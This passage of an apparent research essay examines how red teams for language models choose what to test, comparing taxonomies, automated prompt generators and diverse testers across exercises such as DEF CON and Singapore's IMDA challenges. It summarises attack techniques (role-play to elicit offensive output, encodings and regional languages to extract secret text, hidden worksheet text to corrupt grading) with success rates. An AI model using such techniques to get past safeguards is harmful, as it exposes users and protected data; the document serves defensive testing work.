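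STAR also used *demographic matching*, in which members of a group judged the model's answers to attacks concerning that group. Group members were more likely than outsiders to recognise that the model had broken a rule. If two judges disagreed, a third person considered their reasons before deciding. Matching mainly affects which answers count as failures, but it can also help a team discover more classes of failure, because a team that doesn't recognise an insult will record the attack as unsuccessful and may stop looking there.

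STAR's success rates would not apply to current models because it tested older ones. Its approach to dividing up a search is still relevant, since newer automated systems do much the same thing with software instead of people.

### Software that fills the empty cells

Of the 22 practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, 20 saw red teaming as a search through possible prompts. Four noted that covering a lot of this space can be redundant because many prompts differ by only a few words. An automated generator therefore needs a way to detect underexplored parts of the space.

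Rainbow Teaming, which researchers at Meta and elsewhere introduced in 2024, did this with a grid of risk types and attack styles. The software took a prompt from one cell and had a language model rewrite it to suit another. A second model compared the target's answer to the new prompt with its answer to the prompt already in that cell, and the software kept the prompt that drew the more harmful answer. If the cell was empty, the software filled it with the first usable prompt, which tended to spread attacks across the grid. AutoPI's list of 132 sub-techniques serves a similar purpose.

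*PersonaTeaming* added descriptions of people to this kind of rewriting. It reports that an early automated version had success rates up to 144.1% higher than RainbowPlus, a rival generator, but its prompts were only about as diverse, so personas did not clearly widen the search. The software surprised the professionals who later tried it, but they judged individual suggestions, and nobody counted how many new classes of failure these added.

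*ASPIRE* provides the best evidence that directing software to explore can help. In its comparison, the version that only explored found over three times as many unique vulnerabilities. These were combinations of categories that the researchers had already defined, so the result shows that exploration can cover more of those combinations, but not whether it would reveal a category the researchers had missed.

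### What machines inherit from their human seeds

Most generators start with *seeds*, example prompts that people have written or collected. If the seeds cover only a few kinds of failure, the software may produce thousands of variations on them. Three parts of the process can pass on gaps in what people thought to test, and an invented example helps to distinguish them.

Suppose eight failure classes matter and the seeds come from three of them. The generator makes 1,000 rewrites, each starting from a seed. A rewrite stays in its seed's class 95% of the time and otherwise moves to one of the other seven classes at random. Fifty prompts will change class, and about 36 of these will land in the five classes that had no seeds, or about seven in each. The seeds make the search very uneven, but it can still reach every class.

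Now suppose the software files each prompt under a list of categories that includes only the original three classes. The 36 unusual prompts don't fit any of them, so the software may discard them or file them under the nearest category, where they compete with more polished attacks. The list of categories has then removed ideas that the seeds allowed.

The model that judges whether an attack succeeded can remove more kinds of failure from the results. If its instructions define harm as insults, crime and leaks, it will mark a false but polite medical answer as harmless. A reader of the results would see no failures of that kind and might think the generator had tried and failed to find them.

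Better seeds would therefore fix only part of the problem. An organiser could also have people read a random sample of the discarded prompts and the answers marked harmless. This would take far less work than reading everything, and the sample is the only place where a class of failure missing from both the list and the judge's instructions could show up. It wouldn't reveal a class for which the generator never produced a prompt.

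Using a language model to generate the categories as well would not make the process independent of people, because the model is trained on human writing, which presumably contains far more about famous failures than obscure ones. The model might still list kinds of harm that a particular team doesn't know about, as a colleague from another field would.

### Even inside the list, blind outside it

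The main objection to all these methods is that a list of categories makes people search evenly within it and overlook everything else. The pruned car diagram supports the claim about overlooking, since both students and mechanics gave too little weight to the causes it left out. Employers' keyword lists can have the same effect.

Experiments on brainstorming suggest that groups produce more ideas when a problem is divided into parts. In *Structuring Time and Task in Electronic Brainstorming*, Dennis, Aronson and colleagues (1999) had groups type ideas into shared software. Some groups saw the whole problem at once, while others saw it divided into three subcategories. The groups with the divided problem produced 40% more ideas, which the researchers attribute to members spreading their attention more evenly. Splitting the session into three ten-minute periods made no difference. *Process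 Structuring in Electronic Brainstorming* reports 60% gains in two other experiments, one with business students and one with senior executives.

These large effects suggest that people given one broad question leave much of it unexplored. But the researchers chose how to divide the problem into subcategories, and the results are totals of ideas, so they can't show whether the groups also produced fewer ideas outside the three subcategories.

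Concentrating on one category can also be useful. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2014) reports that exploring a category deeply leads to more original ideas. A red team that spends just twenty minutes on each category in its taxonomy may cover them all but find only obvious attacks.

Lists that go through a system part by part can also miss failures caused by interactions between the parts. Sinha and colleagues point out that these interactions can make a system vulnerable even if each component is safe by itself. For example, a chatbot that handles private messages correctly and a search tool that handles web addresses correctly would each pass a separate check, yet together they could put a private message into a web address and send it to a stranger.

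Testers can limit a list's influence on their ideas by writing down their own before they see it. The team can then use the list to find what they missed. If testers see the list first, nobody will know what they would have thought of without it. Mead's research gives another reason to combine approaches, since people using Security Cards, which are looser than a checklist, found the most types of threat.

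### STRIDE and a tutoring chatbot

A hypothetical chatbot helps pupils aged 11 to 14 with mathematics. It reads worksheets that teachers and pupils upload, stores marks and writes a weekly report for each teacher. Its developer has four testers, who first write down ideas separately. They produce 24 different ideas, but they fall into only four failure classes: doing pupils' homework for them, using offensive language, giving dangerous instructions and revealing other pupils' marks.

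The testers then draw a diagram of the system and go through STRIDE.

| Threat | Attack hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | A pupil who claims to be the teacher will receive the answer key |
| Tampering | Faint text on a worksheet will make the chatbot mark every answer correct |
| Repudiation | If a pupil sends abuse from a shared tablet, the records won't show who wrote it |
| Information disclosure | Asking for the class average with and without one pupil will reveal that pupil's mark |
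| Denial of service | One enormous question will use up the whole class's daily allowance |
| Elevation of privilege | A pupil can persuade the chatbot to change a stored mark |

Information disclosure was already on the testers' list, although the trick with averages is new. The other five classes are additions, which bring the team's total to nine. The team might have thought of the fake teacher eventually, but it would probably have been less likely to think of the problems with shared tablets and the daily allowance, because people rarely post screenshots of such mundane failures.

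Suppose three more classes of failure matter. The chatbot may explain fractions wrongly to a pupil who believes it, praise faulty working to keep a pupil cheerful, or carry on with algebra after a pupil hints that someone at home is hurting him. None of these involves an attacker, and none of STRIDE's six categories points to them. If the team seriously tests all nine classes on its list, its coverage will rise from 33% to 75%, but it will still miss the last of these failures, which may be the worst. The testers might have found it by adding a seventh question, such as "What could go wrong if everyone uses this as intended?", or by having one of them play an unhappy pupil for a whole homework session.

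The five extra classes also take time away from the original four. Suppose the team has 60 hours, each class has a 40% chance of containing a failure, and the chance of finding one follows the same formula as in the bank example, 1 − *e*^(−0.05*h*). If the team splits its time equally among the original four classes, each gets 15 hours, and the expected number of failures found is 4 × 0.4 × 0.53, or about 0.84. With nine classes, each gets just under seven hours, and the expected number is 9 × 0.4 × 0.28, or about 1.02. The team finds more failures on average, but its chance of finding one that exists in a given original class falls from 53% to 28%.

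If the five added classes were only half as likely to contain a failure, the team could expect to find about 0.74 failures with the same equal split, fewer than if it had never used STRIDE. The team could avoid this loss by spending less time on the less likely classes, but it would have to estimate the probabilities itself because STRIDE doesn't provide them.

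## Whether a more varied team finds more kinds of failure

The four people who tested the tutoring chatbot did not think of a pupil hinting that someone at home was hurting him. A school counsellor on the team might well have. Organisers often recruit varied testers for this reason, but they can mean at least four different things by "variety".

| Kind of variety | How the testers differ | Who might join the chatbot's team |
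|---|---|---|
| Professional skill | What they have trained to do | A school counsellor |
| Life experience and demographics | What has happened to them and which groups they belong to | Someone who struggled with mathematics at school |
| Language and culture | Which languages they speak and which customs they know | A parent who speaks Somali at home |
| Distance from the developer | How much they know about the company and depend on it | A teacher whose school doesn't use the product |

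A team can be varied in one way but not in another. Five security engineers from five countries may speak different languages but start with the same attacks, because they all took the same course. People from outside the developer may avoid the predictable choices that an interviewee in *Organization Matters* saw insiders making, but they need time to learn what the product can do.

Variety improves coverage if varied testers find kinds of failure that the same number of similar testers would miss. Finding more failures doesn't show this, because varied teams are often larger and may simply spend more hours testing. Disagreement about which answers are harmful doesn't show it either, since testers may disagree without having attacked the system in any new way.

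### Why overlap matters

The earlier calculation about five threat-modelling teams also applies to five testers. If they work independently and each has a 30% chance of finding any given failure, together they should find 83% of the failures.

Suppose all five share a blind spot. They can recognise only half of the failures, perhaps those that involve an attacker, and each finds 60% of that half. Each tester still finds 30% of all failures on average, but together they find only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or 49%. The table compares these teams with others. "Half A" is the half that the original five can recognise, and "half B" is the rest.

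| Team | Failures found |
|---|---|
| Five testers who can each find any failure (30% chance) | 83% |
| Five who see only half A (60% chance) | 49% |
| Ten who see only half A (60% chance) | 50% |
| Four who see only half A, one who sees only half B (all 60%) | 79% |
| Four who see only half A (60%), one who sees only half B (30%) | 64% |
| Three who see only half A, two who see only half B (all 60%) | 89% |

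Doubling the number of similar testers adds almost nothing to the total. Replacing one of the five testers with someone who sees half B raises it from 49% to 64%, even if the newcomer finds only half as many failures as each colleague. A manager who ranked the testers by how many failures they found would put the newcomer last.

However, the calculation depends on the newcomer seeing what the others miss, and a person's job or nationality doesn't guarantee that. Comparing testers' lists by capture-recapture also wouldn't reveal a blind spot they all share.

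### Reviewers who notice different problems

In 1990, Jakob Nielsen and Rolf Molich reported four experiments in which people examined a user interface and listed its design problems. Computer science students reviewed three of the interfaces. Readers of a Danish computing magazine, most of them professionals, reviewed the fourth, a telephone directory, for a contest. Nielsen and Molich pooled the lists to see what groups of different sizes would have found. The last column below shows what five reviewers would have found if they had worked independently and every problem had been equally easy to notice.

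| Interface | One reviewer | Five reviewers | Five, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videotex service (text pages on a screen) | 51% | 90% | 97% |
| Telephone directory | 38% | 70% | 91% |
| Bank's telephone service | 26% | 63% | 78% |
| Bus company's telephone service | 20% | 55% | 67% |

Five reviewers did much better than one, though not as well as the simple formula predicts. They may have shared a blind spot, but the same shortfall would appear if some problems were harder to notice than others.

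The reviewers of each interface had fairly similar backgrounds, but they still noticed different problems. Adding a person to a team therefore tends to help even if nobody has tried to make the team varied. To show that variety itself helps, an experiment would have to compare a varied team with an equally large team of similar people.

In 2001, Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen reviewed 11 studies of this kind. Average agreement between two evaluators of the same system ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies. Hertzum and Jacobsen attributed much of the disagreement to vague goals, procedures and criteria for what counted as a problem. Two evaluators who listed different problems may therefore have seen the same things but disagreed about which were worth reporting.

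### Bug hunters who find a few bugs each

Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities in an organisation's software. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website that hosts them. The number of bugs found in a programme grew in proportion to *h*^1.10, where *h* is the number of participants, so doubling the participants would multiply the number of bugs found by about 2.14.

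Individuals, by contrast, soon stopped finding bugs. According to the researchers' fitted curve, a person's tenth rewarded bug in a single programme was about 70 times rarer than a first, but only about 11 times rarer when they counted each person's rewards across all programmes. Maillart and colleagues argue that each person has a unique combination of skills and mindset, and so soon runs out of bugs they can find in any one piece of software. They recommend that programmes recruit newcomers rather than put more effort into keeping people who have already done well.

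Their explanation is plausible, but the data also fit other explanations. The data don't include how long anyone spent searching, so a larger crowd may have found more because it worked more hours. People may also have left to earn easier money elsewhere, since older programmes received fewer reports when new ones opened. Programmes usually pay only the first person to report a bug, so fifty identical researchers would also have ended up with a few rewards each.

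The data consist of rewards, so they probably leave out people who searched and found nothing, which would make the crowd look more productive than it was. They also count bugs rather than kinds of bug. The study is good evidence that new people keep finding bugs, but it can't show how much of this is due to differences between people.

### A theorem about diverse problem solvers

People often argue for diverse teams by citing a theorem that the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In their model, every possible answer to a problem has a value, and the aim is to find the best one. Each solver has a method for moving from one answer to a better one, and gets stuck when the method finds no improvement. When one team member gets stuck, another continues from the same answer, and the team stops when nobody can improve it.

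The theorem's main assumptions are:

- A solver never moves to a worse answer.
- No solver reaches the best answer from every starting point.
- For any answer except the best one, at least one kind of solver can improve it.
- One kind of solver performs better on average than all the others.

Hong and Page concluded that if a team is large enough, and the pool of candidates is larger still, a team chosen at random from the pool will almost certainly outperform a team of the pool's best individuals. A very large pool contains many copies of the best kind of solver, so the team of top performers consists of copies who all get stuck in the same places. A large random team almost certainly includes every kind of solver, so someone can always make the next improvement. In Hong and Page's computer simulations, which used less extreme conditions, random teams of ten beat teams of the ten best individuals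 by about two points out of 100.

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson pointed out that the theorem needed an extra assumption to be true, and argued that even then it was trivial. The assumptions already imply that a team with every kind of solver can't get stuck and that the best solver working alone sometimes will. The rest of the proof just pits the first team against copies of the best solver. Thompson also argued that the random teams in the simulations did well because of randomness, not diversity.

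The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the simulation results. That year, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues showed that the outcome depends on the type of problem. Hong and Page had assigned values to answers at random, so doing well on one problem was a weak predictor of doing well on the next. When neighbouring answers had similar values, skill carried over better and teams of top performers could beat more varied teams.

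Thompson's point about the assumptions matters for red teams even if she is wrong about the simulations. The theorem assumes that someone in the pool can make the next improvement. If no candidate would think of the pupil's hint about violence at home, a randomly chosen team will miss it too. The model also concerns a team looking for a single best answer, while a red team wants to find many different failures. The model therefore illustrates how top performers can duplicate one another, but it is not evidence about how often they do.

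The October 2024 exercise on office software could have tested this. Kennedy and colleagues report that the organisers chose its red team from the 30 highest scorers in the public exercise that included the film and television assistant. They describe the team as having a broad spectrum of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines. If the highest scorers used similar tricks, though, selecting by score would have removed some of the variety in the public exercise. A second team chosen at random would have shown whether this happened, but the organisers didn't use one.

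### Crowds that attacked early chatbots

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's first large crowd of red teamers. The 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on models that varied in size and safety measures. They received a short list of example topics but otherwise chose what to attack.

The crowd was less varied in practice than its size suggests. About 50 people made around 80% of the attacks, averaging over 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. Some workers used a template that asked for insults beginning with different letters. Workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, so they could earn more by producing attacks quickly.

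The crowd found some things the researchers hadn't expected, including a small group of attacks about animal abuse and another that sought misinformation in subtle ways. When reviewers sorted a sample of the attacks into 20 topics, they often had to use the label "Other". This suggests that testers with open instructions can go beyond a list. The researchers collected the attacks anonymously and couldn't link them to anyone's background, so the results don't show which testers did so or why. The researchers thought the attacks were more diverse than those in an earlier, smaller collection, but they didn't measure this and attributed at least part of the difference to having more data.

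The crowd also missed some kinds of attack. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to make the models write harmful programs, even though the models had been trained on computer code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found that a model would produce offensive material if they asked it to play a malevolent character, a technique absent from the crowd's attacks. This was a new technique rather than a new class of failure, but it shows that a few insiders can find something that hundreds of outsiders missed.

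The 2023 exercise at DEF CON was larger. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations, or fewer than eight conversations per person. The organisers flew in 220 students from 18 states. Austin Carson, one of the organisers, told KQED that people from different backgrounds have different linguistic styles and ways of thinking.

The exercise wasn't a good test of his argument, because the organisers had already decided what people should look for. Participants chose challenges from a board, with 20 points for eliciting false claims about a historical political figure, for example, and 50 for eliciting bias against a group. There were 21 topics, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. Participants could discover new ways to produce the listed failures, but they had little reason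 to look for others.

ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* describes one of the more useful findings, which required no trick. A chatbot wrote about Qatar's large reserves of high-quality iron ore, though Qatar is not a significant iron producer. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the report on the exercise, concluded that companies should perhaps worry less about elaborate attacks and more about chatbots that confirm users' misconceptions. Ordinary users might be good at finding such failures because they have real misconceptions. But a specialist who had heard of the problem could also write questions with false premises.

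The following year's DEF CON challenge was better suited to finding new kinds of failure. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, participants had to find flaws that the model's documentation did not cover. This change in instructions makes the two years hard to compare, because the second group might have found more new kinds of failure even if its members had been less varied.

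### Testing in other languages

Most red teaming has been in English. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation for 38 AI models that accept speech and found safety testing in a language other than English reported for only three.

They then recruited 52 researchers from seven European institutions to record harmful requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Across eight models, 5.1% of the answers to English requests were unsafe, compared with 10.0% for the other languages. One model, Voxtral, gave unsafe answers to 28% of the requests in French and Spanish, about 15 percentage points more than in English.

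This is strong evidence for testing in more languages, but weaker evidence that varied testers have different ideas. The participants adapted requests from two existing collections, so they were not free to choose what to test. A company that paid one translator for each language could have found much of the same gap. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), government AI institutes describe a joint exercise that extended testing to languages such as Telugu and Kiswahili and likewise included guidelines for translating prompts.

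Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has organised two exercises that gave testers more freedom. In late 2024, people from nine countries looked for cultural stereotypes in four models. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports more than 350 participants, and GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* mentions a group of more than 50 who came together. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* justifies involving so many countries on the grounds that no one party could test across such diverse languages. That is hard to dispute for stereotypes, which outsiders may not know about, but the organisers had again chosen the kind of harm in advance.

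In the second exercise, held in January 2026, over 80 people from 14 countries had three hours to extract secret text from AI applications. Each person faced seven challenges in English and the same seven in a regional language. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that hides the request's purpose from the model | 48% | 59% |
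| Unusual spellings or encodings | 22% | 53% |
| Politeness, authority or local customs | 38% | 26% |
| Disguising the request as a technical task | 46% | 47% |

The difference was largest for unusual spellings and encodings. Attacks that relied on politeness, authority or local customs worked less often in the regional languages than in English, which is surprising if local knowledge was the testers' main advantage.

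The testers' own accounts are better evidence that local knowledge helps. Singaporean testers found that colloquial Malay worked better than formal Malay translated from English. The Vietnamese team solved its easy challenges within 30 minutes, then tried the same approach in other languages, including Malay, with less success. A translator working from a list of English attacks might not have discovered either.

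Some of the contrasts are less reliable. IMDA reports that a tester obtained the secret in Khmer on the first try, while the same question took 58 attempts in English. But in another run the same question failed in Khmer and worked only when the secret text was different. The difference between the English and Khmer results may be real, but a comparison chosen because it is striking probably exaggerates it.

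All these attacks led to the same kind of failure, a leak of protected data. The same people attacked in both languages, so the success rates can be used to compare languages but not testers. The organisers had given everyone a training session on possible attacks, which may have made their ideas more alike. The exercise shows that testers can use local knowledge to come up with new techniques, but the exercise was not designed to find new kinds of failure.

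A participant in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* made the related point that multilingual is not the same as multicultural. If a team translates a list of American stereotypes into Korean, for example, it won't test for prejudices that exist only in South Korea.

### Finding a failure or recognising one

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* concerns one such prejudice, the tendency of some South Koreans to look down on graduates of universities outside the Seoul area. The researchers recruited 20 people who had studied at such universities and asked them to provoke chatbots into expressing the stereotype.

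Participants drew on their own lives. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He asked a chatbot to imagine such a parent interviewing a tutor and then gossiping about the tutor to a friend. Someone without that experience might not have thought of this scene.

But the researchers had no comparison group of people from prestigious universities, who might know the same prejudice as the people it favors. They also gave participants six attack strategies. Participants judged their own results, and those who were more sensitive to bias reported more successes (a correlation of 0.49). These participants may have been better attackers, or may have counted more answers as harmful.

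The researchers chose the stereotype before they recruited anyone, so if testing for it counts as new coverage, that coverage came from the people who designed the study. This suggests that variety among the people who decide what to test may matter more than variety among those who write the prompts, although no experiment here compares the two.

People judge the same answers differently. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate a sample of 1,000 attacks. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attackers was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose only to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. *STAR* (2024) cites several studies in which judgements of offensive or adversarial content varied with people's race, gender and region.

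A red team can lose the benefit of a varied panel by taking a vote. Suppose one person in five would recognise a certain insult. A majority of three judges chosen at random would recognise it only about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³), far less often than a single judge who knows the insult. The team could avoid missing such cases by considering the judges' reasons when they disagree, as *STAR* did.

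Professional knowledge also matters for judging a model's answers. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure their crowdworkers could tell whether a model's instructions for making a bomb or a drug would work. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, a single researcher did the human ratings, and their knowledge limited which claims they could check. *Dark and Bright Side* cites a study in which medical professionals found critical clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. Of the four kinds of variety, professional skill has perhaps the most obvious benefit, because a team can usually tell in advance which expertise it lacks.

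### What variety costs

Asking people to draw on their experience of prejudice can hurt them. In the Korean study, participants' distress rose sharply during the 45-minute task, by about 1.1 standard deviations. They also came away believing that others valued their group less. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20, even after screening out seven applicants who seemed at risk. But participants also reported feeling empowered, and 14 wanted more time.

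By contrast, Ganguli and colleagues report that their crowdworkers generally enjoyed the work and had few negative emotions. Those workers could choose topics they felt comfortable with, while the Korean participants had to ask repeatedly for insults about themselves. An organiser can reduce the harm by letting testers choose or change topics, but may then get fewer tests of the prejudices those testers know best.

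Testers may also refuse to let others use their work. Only half of the participants in *RedVox* agreed to release their recordings publicly, which reduced the collection from 6,118 entries to 3,414. Some worried that people would recognise their voices saying harmful things without knowing the context.

Another risk is tokenism, which means including someone for appearance's sake without giving them any influence. *Organization Matters* cites research by Widder and colleagues in which companies treated AI ethics work as low-status "chores" and often gave it to women or other under-represented staff. The people interviewed for *Organization Matters* had an average age of 26, and only two were women.

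In the overlap calculation, one outsider raised the team's total from 49% to 64%, but only because the team ran the outsider's tests. A team that chose tests by majority vote could reject them all, which is another reason to reserve some tests for ideas that only one person suggested. A single newcomer also can't represent a whole group, since the Somali-speaking parent, for example, may know nothing about the problems of Somali-speaking teenagers.

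### When to hire specialists

Skill can make up for a lack of variety. In 1992, Nielsen compared three groups of people who reviewed the same telephone banking service. On average, novices each found 22% of its problems, usability specialists found 41%, and "double specialists", who also knew about telephone interfaces, found 60%. If reviewers' findings were statistically independent, two double specialists would find 84% of the problems, and it would take eight novices to do better. The earlier experiments suggest that both groups would find fewer problems than this, because reviewers tend to find the same easy ones.

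Some AI tests show a similar gap. Ganguli and colleagues found that certain crowdworkers were particularly effective. In Singapore, only six of the more than 80 testers solved every challenge in both languages. An organisation that mainly wants to know whether a determined attacker could steal its data may learn more from a few such testers than from a large, mixed crowd. Specialists also need less training and waste less time on attacks that stopped working years ago.

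A team of specialists can still be varied, since it can combine a security researcher with a doctor and a child protection officer. Whether to add another specialist of the same kind depends on how many the team already has. Suppose each specialist finds 80% of the failures in half A and none in half B, while an outsider finds only 10% of those in half B. One specialist finds 40% of all failures. A second would raise this to 48%, while the outsider would raise it to 45%, so the second specialist is the better choice. After that, the outsider would still add five percentage points, but any number of similar specialists could add at most two, because they find only failures in half A.
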